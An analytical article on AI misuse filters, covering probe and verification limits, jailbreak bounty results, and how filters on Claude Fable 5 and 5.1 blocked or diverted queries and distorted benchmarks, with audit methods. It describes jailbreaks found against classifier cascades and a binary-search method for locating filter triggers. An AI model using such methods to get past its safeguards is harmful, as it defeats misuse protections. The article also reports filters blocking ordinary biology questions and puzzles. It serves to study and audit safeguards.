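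Neither argument shows that a probe will detect the request. Developers train probes on known kinds of harm, and a model that someone has tampered with could represent a hidden request in an unfamiliar way. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) tested filters with and without access to models' internals. With more computing power, the filters let through fewer harmful outputs, but the rate always levelled off above zero. This doesn't prove that a better filter would also level off, but it suggests that access to internals is not enough by itself.

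A developer who uses a probe partly accepts the claim in the title of Ball and colleagues' paper, because the filter's judgement depends on the base model's own processing of the text. Some separation remains, since the developer trains the probe separately and can change its threshold without altering the model. But a new base model needs a new probe, and outsiders can't run the probe without access to the model's activations.

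### What a formal proof can certify

Testing can find a filter's failures but can't show that there are none left. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to prove that a classifier would flag every text in a defined region. A classifier of the kind they studied turns a text into a list of numbers x1, x2 and so on, then computes

score = σ(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b),

where the weights w and the constant b are fixed after training. The researchers ran 10,000 harmful texts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting lists, with a lower and an upper limit for each number. The lowest score in the box is easy to find: use the lower limit where the weight is positive and the upper limit where it is negative. If that score is above the threshold, so is every other score in the box.

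Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, b is −1, x1 lies between 1 and 2, and x2 lies between 0 and 0.5. The lowest score is σ(2 − 0.5 − 1) = σ(0.5), or about 0.62, which is above a threshold of 0.5, so the threshold passes the test. If x2 can be as high as 2, the lowest score falls to σ(−1), or about 0.27, which is below the threshold, and the proof fails.

The proof failed for all three classifiers that Kezins and colleagues had trained to detect toxic text, even with several smaller boxes. A failure can be a false alarm, because the lowest-scoring point in a box may not correspond to any real text. But here some of the known harmful texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, which ordinary testing would have revealed without a proof.

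The researchers also fitted a smooth probability distribution to the harmful texts and calculated how much of it lay above the threshold. The table shows this modelled share beside results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test texts.

| Classifier and threshold | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts blocked | Modelled share above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, balanced | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT, strict | 100 | 59 | 100% |
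| GPT-2, balanced | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2, strict | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 100 | 3 | 80% |

Llama classifies the test texts best, but it has a lower modelled share than the much weaker GPT-2. BERT reaches 100% only with a threshold that blocks 59 of the 100 harmless texts. An operator who picked a filter by modelled share alone could therefore choose poorly.

Even a successful proof would cover only the classifier's last step. It would not show that a new harmful text lands inside the box, because that depends on the rest of the network, and it would not cover kinds of harm missing from the examples. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They didn't test Anthropic's or Google's filters.

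### When a filter is enough

A filter can be enough when a short program can define the harm exactly, as with the fixed list of secrets. For dangerous advice, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that a good filter makes the system much harder to misuse. Sharma and colleagues measured this on a sample of the prompts people had used against their prototype. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with only safety training, 2% after they added the prompt classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

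No developer has shown that a filter stops every skilled attacker. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak against the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the bounty programme later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Testers have found no universal jailbreak against the version with a probe, but this is only modest evidence that none exists, since the paid testers found none against the cascade either.

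Those testers spent about 1,700 hours on the version with a probe and found one high-risk vulnerability. The tester who found it needed 30 hours. Such a delay would deter many people, but an attacker who succeeds can share the method with others, who can then use it in minutes. The protection from the delay therefore depends on how quickly the operator notices the attack and retrains the filter.

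The rest of the system can fail even when the filter works. During the first test of Constitutional Classifiers, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the responses, but a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens before the system stopped.

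## What did outsiders learn when filters decided which questions Claude Fable 5 answered?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its filters stopped the model from answering most questions about biology and chemistry, and requests related to hacking. In the company's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those requests instead. The filters also targeted distillation, which here means copying a model by training another one on its answers. Anthropic gave a small group of vetted organisations the same model without the cybersecurity filters, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

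Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8, but that average is a poor guide to any one person's experience. Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biology teacher could have triggered the filters in most sessions and an accountant in none. The figure also isn't comparable with the share of test questions that a filter blocks, because a session can contain many requests.

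Flagged requests were handled differently depending on how they reached the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a document on the model's safety and abilities, describes four cases. The API is the interface through which other companies' programs send requests.

| Where the request came from | What happened after a flag | What the user or developer could see |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | The latest Opus model answered | A notice naming the model |
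| API, default setting | Nobody answered | A reason for the refusal, with a category |
| API, with fallback switched on | A designated fallback model answered | A record of the fallback in the response |
| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model answered | A separate event in the session |

### A safeguard that users would not have seen

The first version of the system card described a different policy for requests for help developing frontier language models, such as work on the systems that train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. It might alter the prompt, add a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, or apply small trained changes to its weights. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the software developer Willison (2026), quotes the passage at length.

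Anthropic expected weakened answers to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The rate within those organisations could have been high. About 30% of their requests would have been affected if together they sent 0.1% of all traffic, or 3% if they were heavy users who sent 1%.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that critics objected to the restriction and even more to the secrecy, which they feared would stop academic researchers from benchmarking the model. Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic changed its policy. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason. Anthropic kept the restriction, saying that its terms of service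 forbid using Claude to build competing models and that it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. The system card's list of changes records the revision on 11 June.

Anthropic then suspended access to both models. Its notices include neither a date nor a reason. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a web page that archives the system card, dates the suspension to 12 June and attributes it to a US export-control directive. Anthropic later restored access.

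### Retuning from August to November

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology filter. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The drop was mainly in everyday questions, such as those about interpreting lab results or studying biology at school. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, which by then was a newer model, Claude Opus 5.

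An 85% fall in fallbacks can leave some users no better off. Suppose the old filter caused 900 fallbacks on everyday health questions and 100 on professional research. If the new one removes 850 of the everyday fallbacks and none of the research ones, the total falls by 85%, but a drug researcher notices no difference. Anthropic also described the figure in August as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks, then in September, in *Made with Fable 5.1*, as the fall in how often the filter fired on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. An outsider can't tell which of these two quantities the company measured.

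Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Part of the drop came from a policy change that let anyone use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code. The new filters still blocked the same work on compiled programs, which attackers do more often. A falling intervention rate can therefore reflect a more accurate filter, a more permissive rule, or both.

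Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also explains that the company chose a wider safety margin for the cybersecurity filters because the new model was better at hacking. The filters would still block some harmless requests close to the boundary, but they could make fewer errors overall if they have become better at judging requests further away. The September document defines a false positive as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block". This seems to exclude harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose as part of the margin, although the person asking would consider those false blocks too. The August post, by contrast, counted very low-risk requests inside the margin as false positives.

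In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

### What independent tests measured

The simplest test, and the hardest to vouch for, comes from *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a June report that names no author. It sent Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, and sent the same questions to Opus 4.8 as a control.

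| Subject | Questions blocked for Fable 5 (of 15) |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security | 0 in each |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions through the same software, so the wording of the prompts can't explain the blocks. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The method is easy to repeat, and the biology result fits Anthropic's statement that it blocked nearly everything in that field at launch. An unsigned test of this size is weak evidence for more detailed conclusions. Its headline finding was that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, but if the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear about 10% of the time. The filter blocked none of the 15 computer security questions, which is also compatible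 with a true block rate of up to about 18%. The overall block rate of 36% depends mostly on how many biology questions the test included.

The best-known figures come from Vals AI, a company that tests language models. According to its *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the API refused so many questions that the company used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. This combination scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. The GPQA Diamond score then fell to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. Vals AI's page for the model gives only the higher score, so the newsletter is the source for the lower one.

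Fable 5 got 55.56% of the questions right by itself. If both scores come from the same answers, Opus 4.8 got another 37.62% right, so the filters diverted between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. The upper limit is every question that Fable 5 didn't get right. Within those limits, Fable 5 was right on 89–100% of the questions it answered, and Opus 4.8 on 85–100% of those it received. The fall of nearly 38 points mostly measures how often the filters diverted questions. It is not evidence that Fable 5 is bad at science, and someone using the fallback would have lost little accuracy on these questions.

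Overall scores can hide such effects. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the Vals Index, the company's composite of several tests, only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested the model before its release, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly scientific questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, with Opus 4.8 answering 9% of the questions. Counting those questions as failures would have put the score between 44% and 53%.

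Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports how many tasks involved a fallback model, so readers can work out the pass rates for tasks with and without one.

| Test | Tasks with fallback | Passed with fallback | Passed without | Score counting fallback | Score with fallback as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 32 (16%) | 28 of 67 (42%) | 22.90% | 10.69% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 16 (70%) | 211 of 244 (86%) | 85.02% | 79.03% |

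The filters may have picked out the harder tasks, so the difference between 42% and 16% doesn't show how much better Fable 5.1 is than the fallback models. A tester could check by running the fallback models alone on all 262 tasks and looking at their results on the 67 that the filters left to Fable 5.1.

### Blocks on puzzles about shipping records

In September, *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested 25 models on 600 computer-generated logic puzzles. Each puzzle is hidden in invented documents, such as letters, receipts and logbook entries, and in one version the model also has to work out what the question is. The puzzles are set on ships and in manor houses, hotels, theatres and observatories, but Anthropic's filters still blocked 585 of the 600 attempts with Fable 5.1. One more attempt failed for technical reasons, and the remaining 14 scored between 0.91 and 1.00.

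Eisner reports the average score over all 600 puzzles, scoring a block the same as a completely wrong answer, but warns that this average is only a lower bound for heavily filtered models. Assuming the model would have scored 1 on every blocked puzzle gives an upper bound just as easily.

| Model | Blocked | Average with blocks as 0 | Average with blocks as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 585 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
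| Claude Fable 5 | 206 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 176 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 155 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

For Fable 5.1, the range covers almost every possible score. The 14 answers suggest that the model is good at these puzzles, and several were to puzzles among the hardest in the set. But the filter determined which puzzles the model saw, and the selection may not have been random.

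The filters for Fable 5.1 blocked almost three times as many puzzles as those for Fable 5. Anthropic's reported improvements concern programming sessions and everyday biology, so they don't contradict this result, but they wouldn't have helped predict it either. Eisner didn't establish the cause. Opus 5's filters blocked all 120 puzzles written in formal notation and only some of those in prose, so presentation clearly mattered. The paper's sample puzzle also contains a note that mentions penicillin, which might have been enough to trigger a biology filter. Removing such notes from half of the puzzles would be an easy way to test that guess, and so would recording the category the API returns with each refusal.

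### Should a benchmark score the model or the system?

Evaluators disagreed about what a score for Fable 5 should measure. Some, including Eisner, wanted to measure the model's ability. They treated a block as missing data because the model never attempted the question, and counting it as a failure would mix the filter's behaviour into the score. Others wanted to measure what a customer gets, including refusals and substitutes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* leans this way, arguing that a score without the filters describes a product the public can't buy. It concedes that a score with the filters may not stay accurate, since Anthropic can retune them at any time.

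Neither side is right for every purpose, because the scores measure different things. Someone choosing a chat app should look at the score with fallback. A developer who uses the API without fallback gets no answer when the filter blocks a request, so for that developer a block is a failure. For someone worried about misuse, the most relevant score is the unfiltered model's, since an attacker who gets past the filters can use that model's abilities.

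Anthropic's comparison table for Fable 5.1 handles blocked tasks in more than one way. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, a task scored zero if the safeguards intervened. On most other tests, Opus 4.8 completed the blocked cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 completed the blocked biology tasks. Anthropic discloses this in a footnote, but a reader who compares two columns without reading it could mistake a difference in filtering for a difference in skill.

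The same table contains the most direct measurement of a filter's effect. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. They are the same model under different safeguards, so the filters and the weaker substitutes probably lowered Fable 5.1's score by about five points, though chance variation between runs may account for some of the difference.

An evaluator without access to Mythos can still compare models fairly by restricting them all to the same tasks. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports a similar comparison. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself, it passed 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Over all tasks, with Opus 4.8's contributions included, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%.

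The published summary does not fully explain even these figures. The pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%, and Fable 5 reportedly refused about 35% of tasks. A weighted average with those shares would be 21.0%, not 22.0%, so "refused" and "diverted" must have covered different sets of tasks, or the evaluators weighted them differently. Evaluators could resolve the ambiguity by publishing the outcome of every task and the model that produced it.

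### Telling one refusal from another

A user who gets no answer may have received an error message from the software, a canned refusal that a filter substituted for the answer, or a refusal that a language model wrote. Only the last reflects a model's own training. If the system falls back to Opus 4.8, that model can also decline a request that Fable 5 never received.

The clearest evidence of a filter is a machine-readable label, such as the category in the API's response. Without a label, an auditor can repeat the prompt, because a model that samples its words will usually vary them. If the model's most likely refusal has a probability of 50%, the chance of getting it ten times in a row is about one in a thousand, so ten identical refusals point to a canned message. Getting the same sentence in reply to very different prompts is stronger evidence. Repeating the prompt doesn't help if the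 system always picks the most probable token, because refusals written by the model would then repeat too.

Error messages can be misleading about their cause. In the unsigned MMLU test, Claude Code returned an error stating that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy, even for the question about giraffes. It also returned no answer from Opus 4.8, although other testers found that Claude Code switched models automatically. The difference may come from the software version or how it was run, so an auditor should record both.

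The timing of refusals helps to locate the filter. LatchBio, a biology software company, ran Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks 10,552 times. On biosecurity tasks, most refusals came almost instantly, which suggests that a filter had blocked the request before the model started work. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had begun its analysis. These later refusals typically came after about 1,900 tokens and four commands. In 40% of these cases, the model had opened a file in a format used for biological data, so LatchBio suspects that the data triggered the block. That is plausible, but the 40% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often successful runs opened such files.

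LatchBio also found that refusals depended on the harness, the software that passes tasks and tools to the model. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time with a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time with Claude Code. Opus 5 refused more often with Claude Code than with Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. Each harness adds its own instructions to a task, so a filter may receive different text for the same question. A block rate measured with a single harness therefore reflects both the filter and the harness.

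### Measuring again, because filters change

The article in Understanding AI reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" on 10 June triggered a downgrade to Opus 4.8, but that the same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. Anthropic may have changed the filter in between, or the filter may treat the same question differently from one attempt to the next. One attempt on each occasion isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

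Auditors can detect changes in a filter by sending it a fixed set of prompts several times a day at regular intervals. Suppose an auditor sends the same 200 prompts in two successive weeks, and the filter blocks 60 in the first week and 40 in the second. The prompts whose verdicts changed help show whether the difference is due to chance. If 25 went from blocked to answered and five went the other way, chance is unlikely to be the explanation, since 30 coin tosses split at least that unevenly only about 0.03% of the time. Repeats within a single day show how much the verdicts vary when nothing has changed.

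The auditor should send the same prompts to a control model each time, because an outage or a new version of the harness would tend to affect both models. The prompt set should also include new prompts on the same subjects, because a provider may correct the filter's verdict on an embarrassing example, such as the protein question, while similar questions remain blocked.

Results can change for reasons other than the filter. Between June and September, Anthropic replaced the main model and, for biology, also the fallback model. A better fallback model would raise a score that counts fallback answers, even if the filter diverted the same questions. An auditor therefore needs to track the block rate separately from the quality of the answers.

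### Detecting a substituted model

When a provider doesn't announce a fallback, an auditor can look for a fingerprint, a statistical habit that distinguishes one model from another. Suppose Fable 5 answers "blue" 60% of the time when someone asks it for a random colour, and Opus 4.8 does so 30% of the time. Each "blue" doubles the odds in favour of Fable 5, and each other colour multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If Fable 5 is really answering, the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of

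0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ 0.19

per answer. This is the KL divergence between the two models' answers. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 from even odds means gaining ln 100, or about 4.6, which takes about 24 answers. Questions on which the models differ more need fewer.

A filter that acts only on certain subjects complicates the test, because a question only about colours won't trigger it and Fable 5 will answer every time. The auditor has to put the request for a colour at the end of a question that the filter would flag. That question may change how often a model picks blue, so the auditor must collect the reference answers with exactly the same prompt. Anyone can use Opus 4.8 directly to collect its answers, but the filter prevents Fable 5 from answering that prompt. The auditor can therefore test whether the answers to flagged questions match Opus 4.8's, but has no Fable 5 answers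 to compare them with.

The hidden safeguard that Anthropic dropped would have been even harder to detect. Fable 5 would have written the answers, under an altered prompt or with altered activations or weights, and outsiders had no copy of the altered system for comparison. At 0.03% of traffic, 10,000 ordinary requests would have produced about three weakened answers, all unmarked. An auditor would have had to guess the affected subject, write pairs of equally difficult tasks inside and outside it, and compare the success rates. If the safeguard lowered success from 80% to 70%, detecting the drop reliably would take roughly 290 attempts of each kind. Even then, the tasks might have differed in difficulty without the auditor noticing.

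### What to disclose, and what to withhold

When Anthropic reversed its policy, it gave its argument for secrecy in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower and therefore cause fewer false blocks.

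Visible verdicts can help attackers find what triggers a filter. If one sentence in a 64-sentence request triggers it, an attacker who sees each verdict can find that sentence in six tries by testing half of the remaining text each time. An attacker who sees only a subtle loss of quality may need hundreds of tries to find it. More detailed feedback helps attackers further, as Redwood Research's contractors showed when they used a tool that highlighted influential words.

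But hiding the filter from attackers also hides it from auditors and honest users. People who receive a canned refusal can rephrase the question, complain or go elsewhere, while those who receive a weakened answer may act on it or publish a benchmark result that underrates the model. They also won't report the error, so the provider loses one of its main sources of information about false blocks. Outsiders would also have had no practical way to check Anthropic's claim that the hidden safeguard would rarely affect the wrong people. The company concluded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

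Much of the security benefit survives if the provider announces each intervention but withholds how the filter reached its verdict. For an outside audit to work, each response would need to carry:

- the name and version of the model that wrote it
- a statement of whether a filter intervened, and whether it did so before or during the answer
- a broad category, such as biology or cybersecurity
- a version number for the filter, so that auditors can tell when it changes.

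The system cards and notices for Fable 5 already give the name of the model and, on the API, the category. The provider should also publish block rates by subject, both per request and per session, and explain whether "false positive" includes harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. It can reasonably withhold the numerical scores, thresholds, detailed rules and training examples, which would help an attacker much more than they would help a user. Disclosing the broad category also helps an attacker a little, but without it a puzzle-solver with 585 blocked attempts can't tell which filter to complain about.

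ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the private questions for 30 days. Anthropic later let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without any data retention. It could also let a few trusted evaluators run the same tasks on both Fable and Mythos, so that they could measure the filters' effect directly without publishing anything an attacker could use.
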